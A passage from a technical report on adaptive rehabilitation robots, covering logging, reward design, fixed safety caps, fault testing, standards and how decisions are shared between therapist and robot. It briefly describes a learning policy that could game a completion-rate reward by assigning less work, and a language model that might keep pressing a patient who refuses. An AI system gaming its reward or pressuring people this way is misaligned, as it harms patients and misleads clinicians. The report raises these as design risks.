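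The robot needs to log both the assistance setting and the force it actually delivers during every movement. In Cui's hand exoskeleton study, the success rate rose from 61% to 82% over 20 sessions in four weeks, while assistance fell from 62% to 45%. Together, these changes are much better evidence of progress than the success rate alone. The 24 patients also gained 9.1 Fugl-Meyer points on average, but the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this gain the robot caused. The paper also describes software that enlarges the virtual targets when a patient does well, which makes the success rate harder to interpret because larger targets are normally easier to hit.

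Unassisted test movements complete the robot's record of a patient. In *How Can Robotic Devices Help Clinicians Determine the Treatment Dose*, Pila and Duret (2025) had 36 stroke patients make 80 of these movements before and after four weeks of robot and occupational therapy. They also counted how many training movements were assisted, unassisted or resisted. Of the 23 patients with severe impairment, 12 recovered well, gaining 18 Fugl-Meyer points on average, and 11 recovered poorly, gaining 4. Both groups made 600 to 900 movements a session, so counting repetitions alone would have made their training look equal. But the patients who recovered poorly made 94% of their movements with help, compared with 63% for those who recovered well.

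The poor recoverers started with lower scores, 9 against 15, and probably needed more help because they were weaker, so getting more help doesn't prove that it held them back. The meta-analysis *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* even found preliminary signs that training with robotic help reduces impairment more than matched training without it.

A therapist can read the three records together:

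| Score with help | Amount of help | Unassisted test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Flat | The robot is doing more of the work |
| Rising | Falling | Rising | Recovery |
| Flat | Falling | Rising | Recovery that the adaptation hides |
| Flat | Rising | Falling | Decline that the adaptation hides |
| Rising | Flat | Flat | She has learned to use the robot but does not yet move better without it |

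A test of ten trials like those of Cazenave and colleagues, each with 12 seconds of movement and a 3-second break, takes two and a half minutes. The tests should use the same targets each time and come before training tires the patient. Someone who cannot move at all without help can do them with a small amount of support, as long as that amount is the same in every test.

### Loops that narrow the training

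A robot learns only about the exercises it offers. Suppose 60% of patients succeed at a high reach, the formula counts that average as two attempts (k = 2), and a new patient fails the reach twice in her first week. Her estimated chance of success is then 30%. If the robot offers only exercises with at least a 50% chance, it never offers the reach again, and her estimate stays at 30% even if she could do it by the sixth week.

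The robot can avoid this loop by treating old estimates as uncertain and occasionally retesting exercises it has dropped, for instance in one set out of ten. The therapist should approve the exercises to retest, since a reach that a patient failed because of shoulder pain shouldn't be among them. A log of exercises the robot has not offered for two weeks would also reveal the loop.

The reward can narrow training too. In *Designing Long-Term Interaction for Robot-Assisted Recovery after Critical Injury*, Bettosi, Baillie and Shenkin (2024) planned to reward a coaching robot for a patient's progress since the last session, because abilities and goals change over the months of arm exercise it would guide. One planned reward was the patient's completion rate compared with the previous session. A policy could raise that rate by assigning less work. A patient who completes 8 of 10 repetitions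 on Monday and 6 of 6 on Wednesday has gone from 80% to 100% while doing fewer repetitions. The design includes rules that block some exercises for some patients to prevent dangerous choices, but these wouldn't stop the robot from choosing easy ones.

Another planned reward included engagement, which is a poor substitute for recovery. Cazenave and colleagues' patients rated their enjoyment at 1.29 on a scale from −2 to 2, although their unassisted tracking had not improved. Maximising enjoyment would have given no reason to change the training. Engagement works better as a minimum requirement. The robot should choose whatever improves the patient's unassisted test results, provided she remains willing to come back.

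### Retraining and patients who drop out

Updating a learned model on new data can erase what it learned before. For example, a muscle-signal model retrained on recordings of a patient with her forearm on a table may get worse when she lifts the arm. Wang and colleagues note that retraining every parameter on a few recordings carries the greatest risk of this. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of corrections to it. LoRA matched full retraining on average, at 61%, and the developer can remove the corrections if they make the model worse.

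A model retrained mostly on this year's mildly impaired patients may also get worse for severely impaired ones. Mixing older recordings into the new training data reduces this risk, and a fixed test set that covers every severity band reveals any decline. The new version may need regulatory approval before release.

Dropouts distort the data the model learns from. Suppose five patients each gain 6 points and stay, while five gain nothing and leave. The average gain is 3 points, but it is 6 among those who stayed. A policy that drives away patients who gain little would therefore look better with each retraining. Cazenave and colleagues recruited 40 patients, and 30 finished a programme of only three sessions. *Data-driven analysis of Armeo Spring performance across neurological disorders* (Lui, Latella and colleagues, 2026) analysed progress over 20 sessions using only patients who had completed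 at least that many. Its results describe patients who were able and willing to continue, and a robot that took its expected recovery curve from such data would overestimate how much other patients will recover.

Developers should keep the partial records of patients who stop, note why each one stopped, and compare their starting scores with those of patients who stayed. At home, the robot also has to distinguish a missed session from a technical failure. In the six-week home test of their anxiety-exercise robot, Kian and colleagues logged users' answers and exercises, when the robot was switched on or off, and when users changed its settings.

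### Learning across sessions

Few studies have followed learning systems for more than a month. *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, covers 25 studies, eight of which used reinforcement learning or similar methods. In one of these, patients' virtual training workspace grew by 97% over 20 sessions. In another, patients kept their motor gains at a 12-week follow-up. Both results are encouraging, but a larger training workspace does not necessarily mean that patients can reach farther unassisted, and practice alone could explain part of either gain. Bettosi and colleagues plan to add learning across sessions to their repetition policy, which they have so far tested only in simulation.

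## Setting safety limits and responses to failure

A robot that changes its settings every session will sometimes choose poor ones, because its estimates are uncertain and its patients change. Safety therefore depends on limits the learning software cannot alter, and on planned responses for when a sensor, an estimate or the patient stops providing information.

### Hazards and how often they occur

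| Hazard | How an adaptive robot can cause it | Safeguard outside the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Excess force or speed | Help keeps growing while something blocks the hand | Force and speed caps in the motor controller |
| Joint misalignment | The frame slips as the robot extends the range | Range caps, and a fit check before any increase |
| Fall | The robot reduces body-weight support too soon | A harness and a minimum level of support |
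| Skin injury | More repetitions under the same strap | A repetition ceiling and skin checks |
| Overexertion | The software uses the wrong maximum heart rate | A heart-rate cap that a clinician has confirmed |
| Missed emergency | The model treats a warning sign as noise | A call button and alarms that bypass the model |
| Wrong advice | A language model suggests an unsuitable exercise | A list of permitted exercises for each patient |
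| Wrong patient | The robot loads someone else's settings | Confirmation of identity before loading |

The best counts of adverse events come from walking robots. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* is a systematic review of stationary gait robots, which move the legs while supporting the body in one place. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, by the same team, puts the rate at about 17 adverse events per 100 people trained. Most were musculoskeletal problems or skin and soft-tissue problems such as redness, abrasions and bruises. The team leaves physiological events, such as sudden changes in blood pressure, out of its hazard analysis because exercise itself usually causes them. This makes less sense for a robot that decides how hard the patient exercises.

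Device reports also include rarer injuries. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* summarises an earlier review of exoskeletons for walking over ground, which searched published studies and MAUDE, the US regulator's database of device problems. The review found malfunctions, skin damage and two bone fractures, both caused by misalignment. MAUDE cannot show how often these events occur because it does not record how many people used a device without trouble.

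Software errors can also cause falls. In one study covered by *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, programming errors led to three falls in two participants, and an overhead tether caught the participants.

All these figures probably understate the harm. Five of the 15 articles in that review do not mention whether any adverse events occurred. In *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, only 36 of 87 studies gave any information on adverse events.

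*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, found that adverse events were mostly mild and were most common when patients first wore a device or after training became more intense. An adaptive robot raises the intensity repeatedly, so each increase calls for a skin check and a question about pain.

Fit also affects safety. *The ReWalk ReStore™ soft robotic exosuit* reports device-related events in 13.5% of the trial's first 193 visits. The manufacturer suspected poor fitting and retrained staff at every site, and the rate in the last 75 visits was 1.3%. Patients and staff had also gained experience by then, so retraining may not explain the whole drop.

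### Limits that learning cannot change

In a safe design, the learned policy only proposes a setting. A small separate program checks the proposal against fixed caps on force, speed, range and repetitions, and reduces any value that exceeds its cap. The policy cannot write to the file that holds the caps. An emergency stop, independent of both programs, has its own switch and wiring to the motor power and works even if the main computer freezes.

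Force limits have to suit the patient as well as the machine. *Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation Architecture Supported by a Distributed Data Acquisition System* describes a therapy robot built from a small industrial arm, whose built-in safety system stops it above 250 newtons. Wolbrecht and colleagues needed only roughly 40 newtons, less than a sixth of that, to lift a relaxed arm. An added sensor allows lower limits of 50 newtons and 8 newton-metres, and staff can restrict the robot to the patient's range of movement. The developers consider these measures sufficient for someone late in rehabilitation who has regained most of their strength, so weaker patients need more protection.

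The load on a joint depends on the arm's position as well as the force applied, so a force cap alone does not limit it. A 50-newton push across the arm produces a torque of 30 newton-metres at the shoulder when the hand is 60 cm away, but 15 when the arm is bent and the hand is 30 cm away. The software should therefore also calculate and cap the torque at each joint.

Training load needs an absolute limit as well as a limit on the size of each change. If the robot may raise resistance by 5% a session, 10 newtons can become about 27 after 20 sessions without breaking the rule. Repetitions also need a daily limit, because a policy that caps the repetitions in each set can still add sets.

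When the separate program reduces a proposed setting, the log must record the setting that the robot actually used. Otherwise the policy will learn that 12 repetitions were easy when the patient did 8. Frequent reductions mean that the policy often proposes settings above its limits, and a developer should find out why before anyone raises those limits.

### Working out a heart-rate limit

The Karvonen formula converts a chosen exercise intensity into a heart rate:

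target = rest + fraction × (maximum − rest)

A 60-year-old woman has an age-based maximum of 220 − 60 = 160 beats a minute. If her resting rate is 70 and the chosen fraction is 0.6, the target is 70 + 0.6 × 90 = 124. If she takes beta-blockers and an exercise test on her usual dose gives a measured maximum of 130, the target falls to 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 106. Training at 124 would then use 54 of her 60 available beats, or 90% of her reserve instead of 60%.

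If she has had no exercise test, the beta-blocker formula from the start of the report (164 minus 0.7 times age) gives a maximum of 122 and a target of about 101. The robot should never treat an empty medication field as "no beta-blockers". Until someone has checked her medication, it should use the lower target and also ask for exertion ratings.

Only staff should change the maximum heart rate set for a patient, after a test or a change of medication. If the robot learned the maximum from the highest heart rate it had recorded, one false reading of 170 from a loose strap would raise the patient's target to 130, her true maximum. The robot also needs separate warning and emergency thresholds above the target, like those that therapists set in the Bogotá heart clinic.

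### Trying new settings without leaving the safe range

A learning robot has to try settings it has not used before with a patient. Safe exploration methods restrict these trials to settings the available evidence supports.

Suppose the robot is choosing how much resistance to add. The patient rates shoulder discomfort from 0 to 10, and 4 is the limit. At 12 newtons she gives a rating of 1.5. If the developer assumes that discomfort never rises by more than half a point for each extra newton, it cannot exceed 4 at 17 newtons, so the robot may try anything up to 17. If her ratings can be a full point too low, the safe range ends at 15. Each new rating can extend the range a little. Algorithms such as SafeOpt refine this with a statistical model that estimates the plausible results of each untried setting, and they try a setting only if all those results are acceptable.

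The guarantee is mathematical, but it depends on assumptions that patients can break:

- **The starting setting is safe.** The method cannot find this out for itself, so a therapist has to choose the setting.
- **Small changes have small effects.** A shoulder can be painless at 80 degrees and hurt sharply at 90.
- **The measurement captures the harm.** A patient with little feeling in her arm may report no discomfort while a strap damages her skin, and soreness may not appear until the next day.
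- **The patient stays the same.** A setting that was safe on Monday may not be safe after a bad night or a new injury.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. If the method keeps each patient within the limit with 99% probability, up to 10 patients in 1,000 may still exceed it.

Other methods protect patients less directly. A shield blocks any action that a set of rules classifies as dangerous, which works only if the rules are complete and the robot has estimated the patient's state correctly. Some reinforcement-learning methods instead keep an average below a limit. Discomfort ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 over five sets average 3 and would satisfy a limit of 4, although the last set should have ended early. Training in a simulator protects patients only from the dangers that the simulator includes, and Bettosi and colleagues' simulator left out pain.

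Whichever method the developer chooses, the fixed caps should stay in place around it.

### When information is missing or contradictory

The right response to a lost signal depends on what the robot uses it for.

| Lost signal | Response |
|---|---|
| EEG or another estimate of engagement | Continue with the last settings the therapist approved, and stop adapting |
| Heart rate | Ease the exercise, ask the patient to check the strap and ask for exertion ratings. Stop if her care plan requires heart-rate monitoring |
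| Joint angle or force in a contact robot | Stop, because the motor control depends on these readings |
| Camera on a coaching robot | Tell the patient that the robot cannot see her, and stop counting and correcting |
| Connection to staff or an emergency contact | Do not start a session. If the connection fails during one, bring the exercise to an end and sound an alarm in the room |

The robot should not restart training automatically when it regains the signal. It should first check that the reading is plausible and that the patient is ready.

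A patient who falls silent may be concentrating, may not have heard, or may have fainted. In a contact robot, joint angles can't distinguish these cases, because the motors will keep moving an unconscious person's arm along the correct path. A sudden drop in the force the patient exerts is more informative. If she is silent and her force has dropped, the robot should stop and ask her, aloud and on the screen, to press a button. If she doesn't respond within perhaps 15 seconds, it should call for help. A patient with aphasia needs to agree on a signal with staff before the first session.

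Stopping the robot can also be dangerous. Cutting motor power can drop a weak arm or leave a standing patient without support, while a rigid hold can trap a limb in spasm. The developer has to choose a way of stopping for each hazard, such as lowering the arm slowly, holding it with some give, or keeping a standing patient upright until staff arrive.

When signals conflict, Zhu, Wang and Shang's dual-arm robot passes short descriptions of them to a small language model, which chooses whether to continue, soften the movement or stop. Softening halves the range of movement and makes each cycle 60% longer, which cuts the peak speed to about 31% of normal. When the robot stops, it holds the limb where it is rather than dragging it back to the centre.

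In their tests, a healthy person acted out four situations, and the robot chose the correct response every time. When the camera showed the person lying back and the torque jumped, the robot continued if the seat switch showed that they were still seated and stopped if the switch showed that they were not. When the leg trembled, the robot softened the movement, but stopped if the face also showed pain.

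In the larger test, the model was 98.5% accurate on 2,000 held-out cases, but in 12 of the 1,129 cases that called for a stop it only softened the movement, so the robot would have kept moving the user when it should have stopped. The model was also wrong in 12 of the 40 cases that called for carrying on as normal. Most moments in a real session are ordinary, so a 30% error rate in those conditions would mean frequent needless slowing. A hard-wired stop for clear dangers, such as high force or an empty seat, would leave the model to handle only the ambiguous cases.

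### Testing the responses by injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and checking how the robot responds. The developer can begin by replaying recorded sessions with altered signals, then test the robot on an artificial limb, and only then on a healthy volunteer holding the stop button. The tests should make each signal fail in several ways, such as disappearing, freezing at its last value, arriving late, drifting, or jumping to an impossible number.

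Frozen signals are often more dangerous than missing ones, because the software may treat them as normal. A heart rate that stays at exactly 96 through a minute of hard exercise probably comes from a faulty sensor. In Zhu and colleagues' robot, only the seat switch distinguishes a person lying back safely from a person falling. If the switch sticks in the "seated" position, the software receives the same data for both and may keep moving a patient who has fallen. Jamming the switch on purpose would show whether another sensor catches the error.

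Testers should also measure how quickly the robot responds. Its whole decision loop takes up to 240 milliseconds. If the target point moves at 20 cm a second and something blocks the hand, the target travels up to another 4.8 cm before the robot reacts. With a spring stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, that adds up to 96 newtons, nearly twice the 50-newton cap above. The fast motor controller must therefore enforce the force cap without waiting for the language model.

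Tests also need enough repetitions to show that failures are rare. Zhu and colleagues ran each situation three times, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, which is practical with replayed recordings.

*Standardized Testing and Quantitative Safety Assessment for Upper Limb Rehabilitation Robots* (2026) gives a broader checklist for arm robots, covering range of motion, force, speed, fault detection, spasticity detection, warnings and the emergency stop.

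### What the standards require

IEC 80601-2-78, a safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers only medical robots that physically interact with an impaired patient to treat, assess or compensate for a problem with movement (IEC, 2024). It includes an overview of stopping procedures, a clause on fault conditions and a list of functions that may count as essential performance, meaning that their loss could create an unacceptable risk.

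It also brings in IEC 60601-1-10, which governs how manufacturers develop physiologic closed-loop controllers. These controllers measure something in the body and adjust the device to keep that measurement near a chosen value. A robot that changes treadmill speed to hold a patient's heart rate at 106 beats per minute would probably count as one.

In its 2024 amendment, IEC also requires manufacturers to treat a foreseeable loss of situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what the device is doing, as a possible source of errors in use. The instructions must also explain the device's operating principles. These requirements matter more when the robot adapts, because a therapist who set 10 newtons of help on Monday may find 6 on Friday and not know why. IEC recommends that countries wait at least three years after publication, until March 2027, before making the amended text mandatory.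 IEC's (2026) draft of the next edition ties the scope to autonomy, so it covers a machine that passively moves a joint only if the machine has some autonomy.

ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots outside medicine, such as those that fetch things or help a person out of a chair, and includes a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. According to BSI's consumer guide, *Robots at your service*, manufacturers have to make wrong decisions less likely and limit the harm when one occurs. One example is a robot that carries people and checks that the passenger is seated before it moves. A companion document to the standard, BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1*, includes methods for testing the reliability of autonomous decisions.

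Guidance from ISO (2019) puts full responsibility for a robot's autonomous actions on the manufacturer. It also calls for a new risk assessment if someone alters the software beyond the limits the manufacturer specified. Fixed caps help because they give the manufacturer a defined range to assess, and learning within that range is easier to defend. To reduce risk, the guidance puts safer design first, then protective devices, then warnings to the user.

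ISO is replacing the 2014 edition with a revision, which it lists as a final draft, that covers service robots more generally but still excludes medical uses. An earlier draft (ISO, 2024) has clauses on assistive forces and on joint injuries from assistance that exceeds the range of motion. It also defines a low-power wearable robot as one that the user can overpower, so a device that is low-power for a healthy person may not be for someone with a weak arm.

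The robot's purpose decides which standard applies. The same exoskeleton is a medical robot under IEC 80601-2-78 if it compensates for a disability and a personal care robot under ISO 13482 if it helps a healthy carer lift someone. *Research and Experimental Testing of a Remotely Controlled Ankle Rehabilitation Exoskeleton Prototype* (2025) lists both standards for its device, although each excludes the robots the other covers. A coaching robot that treats patients without touching them fits neither, because IEC 80601-2-78 requires physical interaction and ISO 13482 excludes medical use. Its developers have to rely on general medical-device standards, such as ISO 14971 for risk management, and set their own limits on exercise dose and advice.

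## Dividing decisions between therapist and robot

A robot can still choose badly within fixed limits. Under a 50-newton cap, it could help a patient with 5 newtons of force or 45, and either might be wrong for her. The developer and the clinic therefore have to settle, for each kind of decision, whether the robot acts alone, proposes a change for approval or leaves the choice to the therapist.

### Who should decide what

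Whether the therapist or the robot should make a decision depends mostly on whether the decision is reversible, how urgent it is and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Force during a movement | Robot | A person cannot react many times a second, and the next movement can correct an error |
| A rest, an easier set or a stop | Robot | Waiting could do harm, and a needless rest costs a minute |
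| Repetitions and target distance within an approved range | Robot, with later review | The next set can reverse the change, though soreness may appear only the next day |
| A new movement, or any setting outside the range | Robot proposes, therapist approves | It could hurt a weak shoulder, and it can wait until the next session |
| Less body-weight support while standing | Therapist, in the room | Nobody can undo a fall |
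| Limits, goals and the end of treatment | Therapist, with the patient | The choice depends on medical history and wishes that sensors do not record |

A robot's permission to make an exercise easier is separate from its permission to make it harder. But a robot that has made the exercise easier three sessions in a row should tell the therapist, because the patient is losing practice.

When the robot makes all the fast decisions, therapists who only supervise can no longer feel how the limb responds (Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues, 2023, *Neurorehabilitation robotics*). Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues describe a walking system that restores this feeling by giving the therapist a small handle that moves with the patient's leg. Pushing the handle makes the robot push the leg. They also suggest that a therapist's help, which varies from step to step, may stop patients from getting used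 to a predictable force. But continuous control demands constant attention, and a brief lapse could turn help into resistance. Nobody has shown that patients recover better this way, so a sensible compromise is for the robot to handle routine practice and the therapist to take the handle for assessments.

### Approving each change, a range, or neither

Suppose a therapist has 20 patients who each train for 45 minutes three times a week, and the robot evaluates a possible change eight times a session. The times in the table are assumptions.

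| Method | Therapist's work each week | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 480 decisions, or 2.7 hours at 20 seconds each | Someone has to be available throughout 45 hours of sessions, unless they overlap |
| Approve a range in advance | 20 ranges, or 1.7 hours at 5 minutes each | A very wide range permits almost anything |
| Review afterwards | 60 sessions, or 2 hours at 2 minutes each | The patient has already done the exercise |

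Combining the last two methods works better than using either alone. The therapist approves a range, such as 8 to 12 repetitions with the target 20 to 30 cm away, and then reviews only the unusual sessions. If one session in five takes five minutes to review, the total is again about 2.7 hours, but the therapist can choose when to do the work. The range should expire after a week or two, so that an old approval doesn't cover a patient whose condition has changed.

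### How therapists teach robots

Therapists can also influence the decisions the robot makes alone by showing it what they would do. The simplest way is to record their choices. Molle, Tamantini and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning of Physiotherapists in Adapting Robot Control Parameter*, paired ten patients with shoulder problems with ten physiotherapists for one session each on a robot arm. After every nine movements, the therapist checked the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and force on a screen, then pressed a button to raise, keep or lower the stiffness that held the arm to its path. A neural network learned to predict these choices from the measurements.

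On patients left out of the training data, the network's choices had an average correlation of 0.56 with the therapist's, compared with −0.12 for an older rule that reduces help when the patient's mechanical power rises by more than 10%. The network's average F1 score was also 15 points higher, but the gap varied so much between patients that it was not statistically significant.

The data set has 1,436 rows but only about 80 decisions, eight per patient. Some of these decisions were probably easy to predict, because the screen disabled "raise" at the highest level and "lower" at the lowest, and the network's inputs included the current level. The researchers ran the comparison on recordings, so the network has not yet set the stiffness for a patient. In their design, the therapist's choice always overrides the network's.

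Therapists can also teach a robot by pushing on it. Hou, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input*, connected two identical robot arms, one for the patient and one for the therapist. The therapist's arm replays the patient's movement. If the therapist pushes on it with more than 10 newtons, the software bends the path at that point for the next round and leaves the rest close to the patient's own way of moving. Above that threshold, the software uses only the direction of the push, and the size of the bend depends on how far the patient's average path is from the intended one.

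After ten rounds, a regression model had learned which corrections went with which deviations and could supply the corrections without the therapist. Two able-bodied laboratory members took part in the test, one wearing an elastic band to imitate weakness. With a stiffer band, the "patient" still achieved the intended movement using only the learned corrections. The model has to learn each task separately.

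The system that Lachner and Geiger developed at MIT learns from movement and force together. In *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (Geiger, Asfour and colleagues, 2025), an operator wears a headset that tracks the hand, and the robot copies the hand's movement. The hand moves freely, but the robot meets resistance from whatever it touches, so the two positions diverge, and a sensor records the force. A generative model learns from these recordings to estimate where the robot would be if nothing were pushing on it.

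The software uses that estimate to soften the robot's spring. It lowers the stiffness by twice the force divided by the gap, so a force of 4 newtons and a gap of 2 cm reduce it by 400 newtons per metre, half of the normal 800. The software softens the spring less in the direction where the gap is largest, so that the robot can still finish its task. If a patient's arm lagged straight behind on the path, the robot would still pull at nearly full strength, which may be more help than she needs.

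The training data totalled 1.6 hours. Eight healthy adults let the robot move an arm through rehabilitation exercises, sometimes relaxing and sometimes cooperating, and an operator also guided the robot over obstacles. The robot then crossed the obstacles smoothly and fitted round, square and star-shaped pegs into holes, succeeding in all 30 attempts with each shape. With a fixed stiffness, it succeeded 30, 4 and 0 times, respectively. These results show that the method controls contact well, but the paper reports no test in rehabilitation. According to Wilson (2026), in *Personalized physical therapy*, the team is now recording therapists who wear force-sensing gloves while treating patients at a rehabilitation centre in Munich.

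The teacher of a coaching robot shows it what to say and when, rather than what forces to apply. A fitness instructor could watch the robot lead a workout, see each remark on a tablet before the robot makes it, and accept, cancel or replace it. Each response gives the software an example to learn from. The developer also has to decide how the software treats suggestions the instructor doesn't answer. If it counts them as approved, an instructor who is busy helping someone will confirm the robot's mistakes.

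### What a copy of one therapist leaves out

Therapists agree about some settings much more than others. In van Dellen, Aurich-Schuler and Labruyère (2023), *Within- and between-therapist agreement on personalized parameters for robot-assisted gait therapy*, pairs of therapists from one Swiss team independently set a walking robot for the same 12 children and adolescents. The walking speeds they chose typically differed by only 0.2 km an hour. Their settings for the robot's assistance, on a scale from 40 to 200, typically differed by 15 points for moderate training and 20 for hard training, and by as much as 60. On average, therapists set assistance 43 points lower for hard training than for moderate, so two therapists could disagree by more than the usual difference between moderate and hard training.

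Therapists were not fully consistent with themselves either. When they set the robot again three to seven days later, the assistance they chose for hard training typically differed by 20 points from their first choice, though the child may also have changed. A robot that copies one therapist therefore reproduces one person's judgment, which might be partly different a week later. *Automatic versus manual tuning of robot-assisted gait training*, which compared software's settings with a therapist's, has the same weakness because only one experienced therapist did the manual tuning.

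Training the software on several therapists' decisions helps, but simply averaging their settings can give a worse result than following any one of them. Van Dellen and colleagues note that one therapist may choose high assistance so that the patient can build strength by pushing against the robot, while another chooses low assistance to let the patient explore. A setting halfway between may serve neither aim. Recording the therapist's goal with each setting would let the software learn the two strategies separately.

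Software that learns to copy a therapist's decisions also lacks what the therapist learns by talking to the patient. *The Three Laws of Neurorobotics*, a review, recommends keeping therapists in the loop partly because they ask patients about fatigue, pain and emotional stress. If a therapist lowers the resistance because the patient mentioned a sore shoulder, and the log holds only force and heart rate, the software will attribute the change to one of those. Letting the therapist record a reason with one tap ("pain", "tired", "too easy") would prevent this.

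### When therapists rely on the robot's estimates

The system can also influence the therapist. *A human-AI collaborative approach for clinical decision making on rehabilitation assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2021) reports that therapists agreed more closely on their assessments when a system showed them an analysis of the patient's movement, with an average F1 of 0.71 compared with 0.66 without it. Closer agreement is useful for consistent care, but it doesn't prove better accuracy, because two therapists who follow the same wrong analysis will also agree.

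In a later experiment, Lee, Ng and colleagues tested how therapists respond to wrong analyses (*Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*). Sixteen therapists judged videos of stroke survivors before and after seeing the software's verdict, which was wrong in half of the cases. One version of the software highlighted the movement features behind its verdict. The other also let therapists explore similar patients first, to learn where the software does well. The table shows the F1 scores before and after therapists saw the verdict.

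| Version | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 84 → 88 | 79 → 68 |
| Features and similar patients | 87 → 88 | 86 → 79 |

Wrong advice hurt therapists' decisions more than right advice helped them. The researchers conclude that the similar patients helped, and wrong advice did less harm with them. But the abstract reports a 2.7-point gain in right decisions, while the paper's table gives 88.9% and 89.6%, a difference of about one decision in 128.

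How much the software helps in ordinary use depends on how often it is wrong. If it were wrong in one case out of five, the features-only version would raise the average score by about 1 point (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 11), while the other version would lower it by about 0.6. Both figures are rough because F1 scores do not average exactly and the sample is small, but they suggest that a fairly accurate estimate may add very little for a therapist who is already good at the task.

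Explanations help when they let people see the error for themselves. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made the mistake more obvious. Other explanations mainly make people trust the system more. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that give the range of values that would have changed the verdict. They increased reliance only when people could see all the relevant information, and more reliance helps only when the advice is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which reasons why the advice might be wrong reduced overreliance more than supporting reasons did, and proposes showing the reasons against the advice when a person's trust is high.

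For a therapy robot, this favours evidence that a therapist can check. A therapist can examine a three-second clip of the shoulder rising, shown next to the same movement with the better arm, but not a bare label such as "Compensation, 87%". Trust can also change what therapists prescribe, as it may have in Bogotá, where patients trained harder once staff were familiar with the monitoring system.

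For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students about what they would need before relying on such software. Besides its accuracy, they wanted benchmarks, information about its practical benefits and a chance to try it. The most useful benchmark is probably how often two therapists agree, since an F1 of 0.77 looks poor compared with a perfect score of 1 but not compared with therapist agreement of 0.78.

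### Practitioners on robot-led sessions

Practitioners who have tried robot-led exercise are mostly positive about it but have doubts about using it at home. In *Exercise Specialists' Evaluation of Robot-led Physical Therapy for People with Parkinson's Disease* (Lamsey, Wells and colleagues, 2025), 11 specialists, seven of them physical therapists, did about an hour of stretching with a mobile robot. The robot measured each person's range on both sides, held out a soft target and moved it between sets according to the person's performance.

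Eight specialists commented positively on how engaging the robot was and five commented negatively, with some doing both. Five thought it could help patients keep exercising at home, but three had doubts. One expected that patients "would probably use it one or two times" before losing interest. The specialists made these predictions after a single session, and they do not have Parkinson's disease themselves.

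Bettosi, McKeever and colleagues (2026), in *Practitioner Insights of Autonomous Robot-Led Physiotherapy in the Community*, showed a robot for shoulder exercises to 32 practitioners. The practitioners stressed that it has to fit clinical workflows and the places where people use it, and described different needs for stroke patients and for people with muscle and joint problems. A clinic may therefore need to divide decisions differently for each group. Someone recovering from shoulder surgery may manage well with a wide range and a weekly review, while a stroke survivor with poor awareness of one side may need a therapist nearby.

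### One therapist, many patients

A therapist assigned to supervise a robot can end up doing little actual supervision. Vianello, Short and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-mediated physical Human-Human Interaction in Neurorehabilitation*, warn that less experienced therapists may retreat into passive supervision and small adjustments of settings. The risk grows with the number of patients. Suppose each patient needs the therapist for 10% of the session, at random moments. With four patients training at once, two or more need help simultaneously about 5% of the time, and with eight patients, about 19%.

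A review screen should direct the therapist's attention to the patients who need it. For each patient it could show:

- the last unassisted test next to the first one, with the amount of help the robot gave in between
- what the robot changed, and the patient's own answers in her words
- any request for approval, with the clip or reading behind it
- missing data, shown as missing

For a sample of patients, the screen should hide the robot's estimate until the therapist has entered one. Lee and colleagues mention this as a way to reduce overreliance. The clinic can also mix in old recordings with known errors and count how many the therapist catches. If a therapist approves 100 proposals in a row at three seconds each, the approvals mean little, and the clinic should cut the number of proposals or patients.

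Hasson and colleagues suggest that software could detect when the robot's control is not good enough and a therapist has to step in. A rule for calling the therapist also has to cover what happens if nobody answers.

| Event | Who the robot contacts | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, sudden weakness, a fall or an unresponsive patient | Emergency contact, at once | Call the emergency services |
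| New pain, or two stops without a clear reason | Supervising therapist, during the session | End the session after two minutes |
| Three eased sessions in a row, or a request for harder exercise | Therapist's review list, within two working days | Keep the current settings |

Under this rule, a therapist's lack of response never counts as approval. A remote therapist cannot catch a falling patient, so standing exercises at home need a capable person in the room or a harness.

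### The patient's right to refuse

The patient can refuse a repetition, an exercise or the whole session without giving a reason. The robot may ask once whether something hurts, because the answer affects her safety, but it should not argue. This needs to be a firm rule if a language model writes the robot's encouragement, since a model instructed to keep patients exercising may go on trying to persuade her.

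The patient can override the robot's settings. If she asks for more rest, an easier set, or less help at the same difficulty, the change takes effect at once, unless less help could make her fall. If she asks for harder exercise, the change takes effect within the approved range, and requests beyond that range go to the therapist. She should also be able to turn off adaptation and train on fixed settings, or ask for a person instead of the robot.

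When a patient refuses an exercise, the log has to record a refusal, not zero repetitions out of ten. Otherwise the patient model will lower its estimate of her strength and offer easier exercises, although she may have refused only because she had a visitor. Repeated refusals should lead to a conversation about her goals, since the exercise may be unrelated to the activities she wants to resume.

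A patient can refuse a decision more easily when she knows whether the therapist or the robot made it. Hasson and colleagues point out that a robot's malfunction can destroy a patient's trust in the therapist, even when the therapist did nothing wrong. The robot can make clear who decided what by saying, "Your therapist set 8 to 12 repetitions, and I suggest 10 today. Is that all right?"

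## Testing the adaptation, from recorded data to randomised trials

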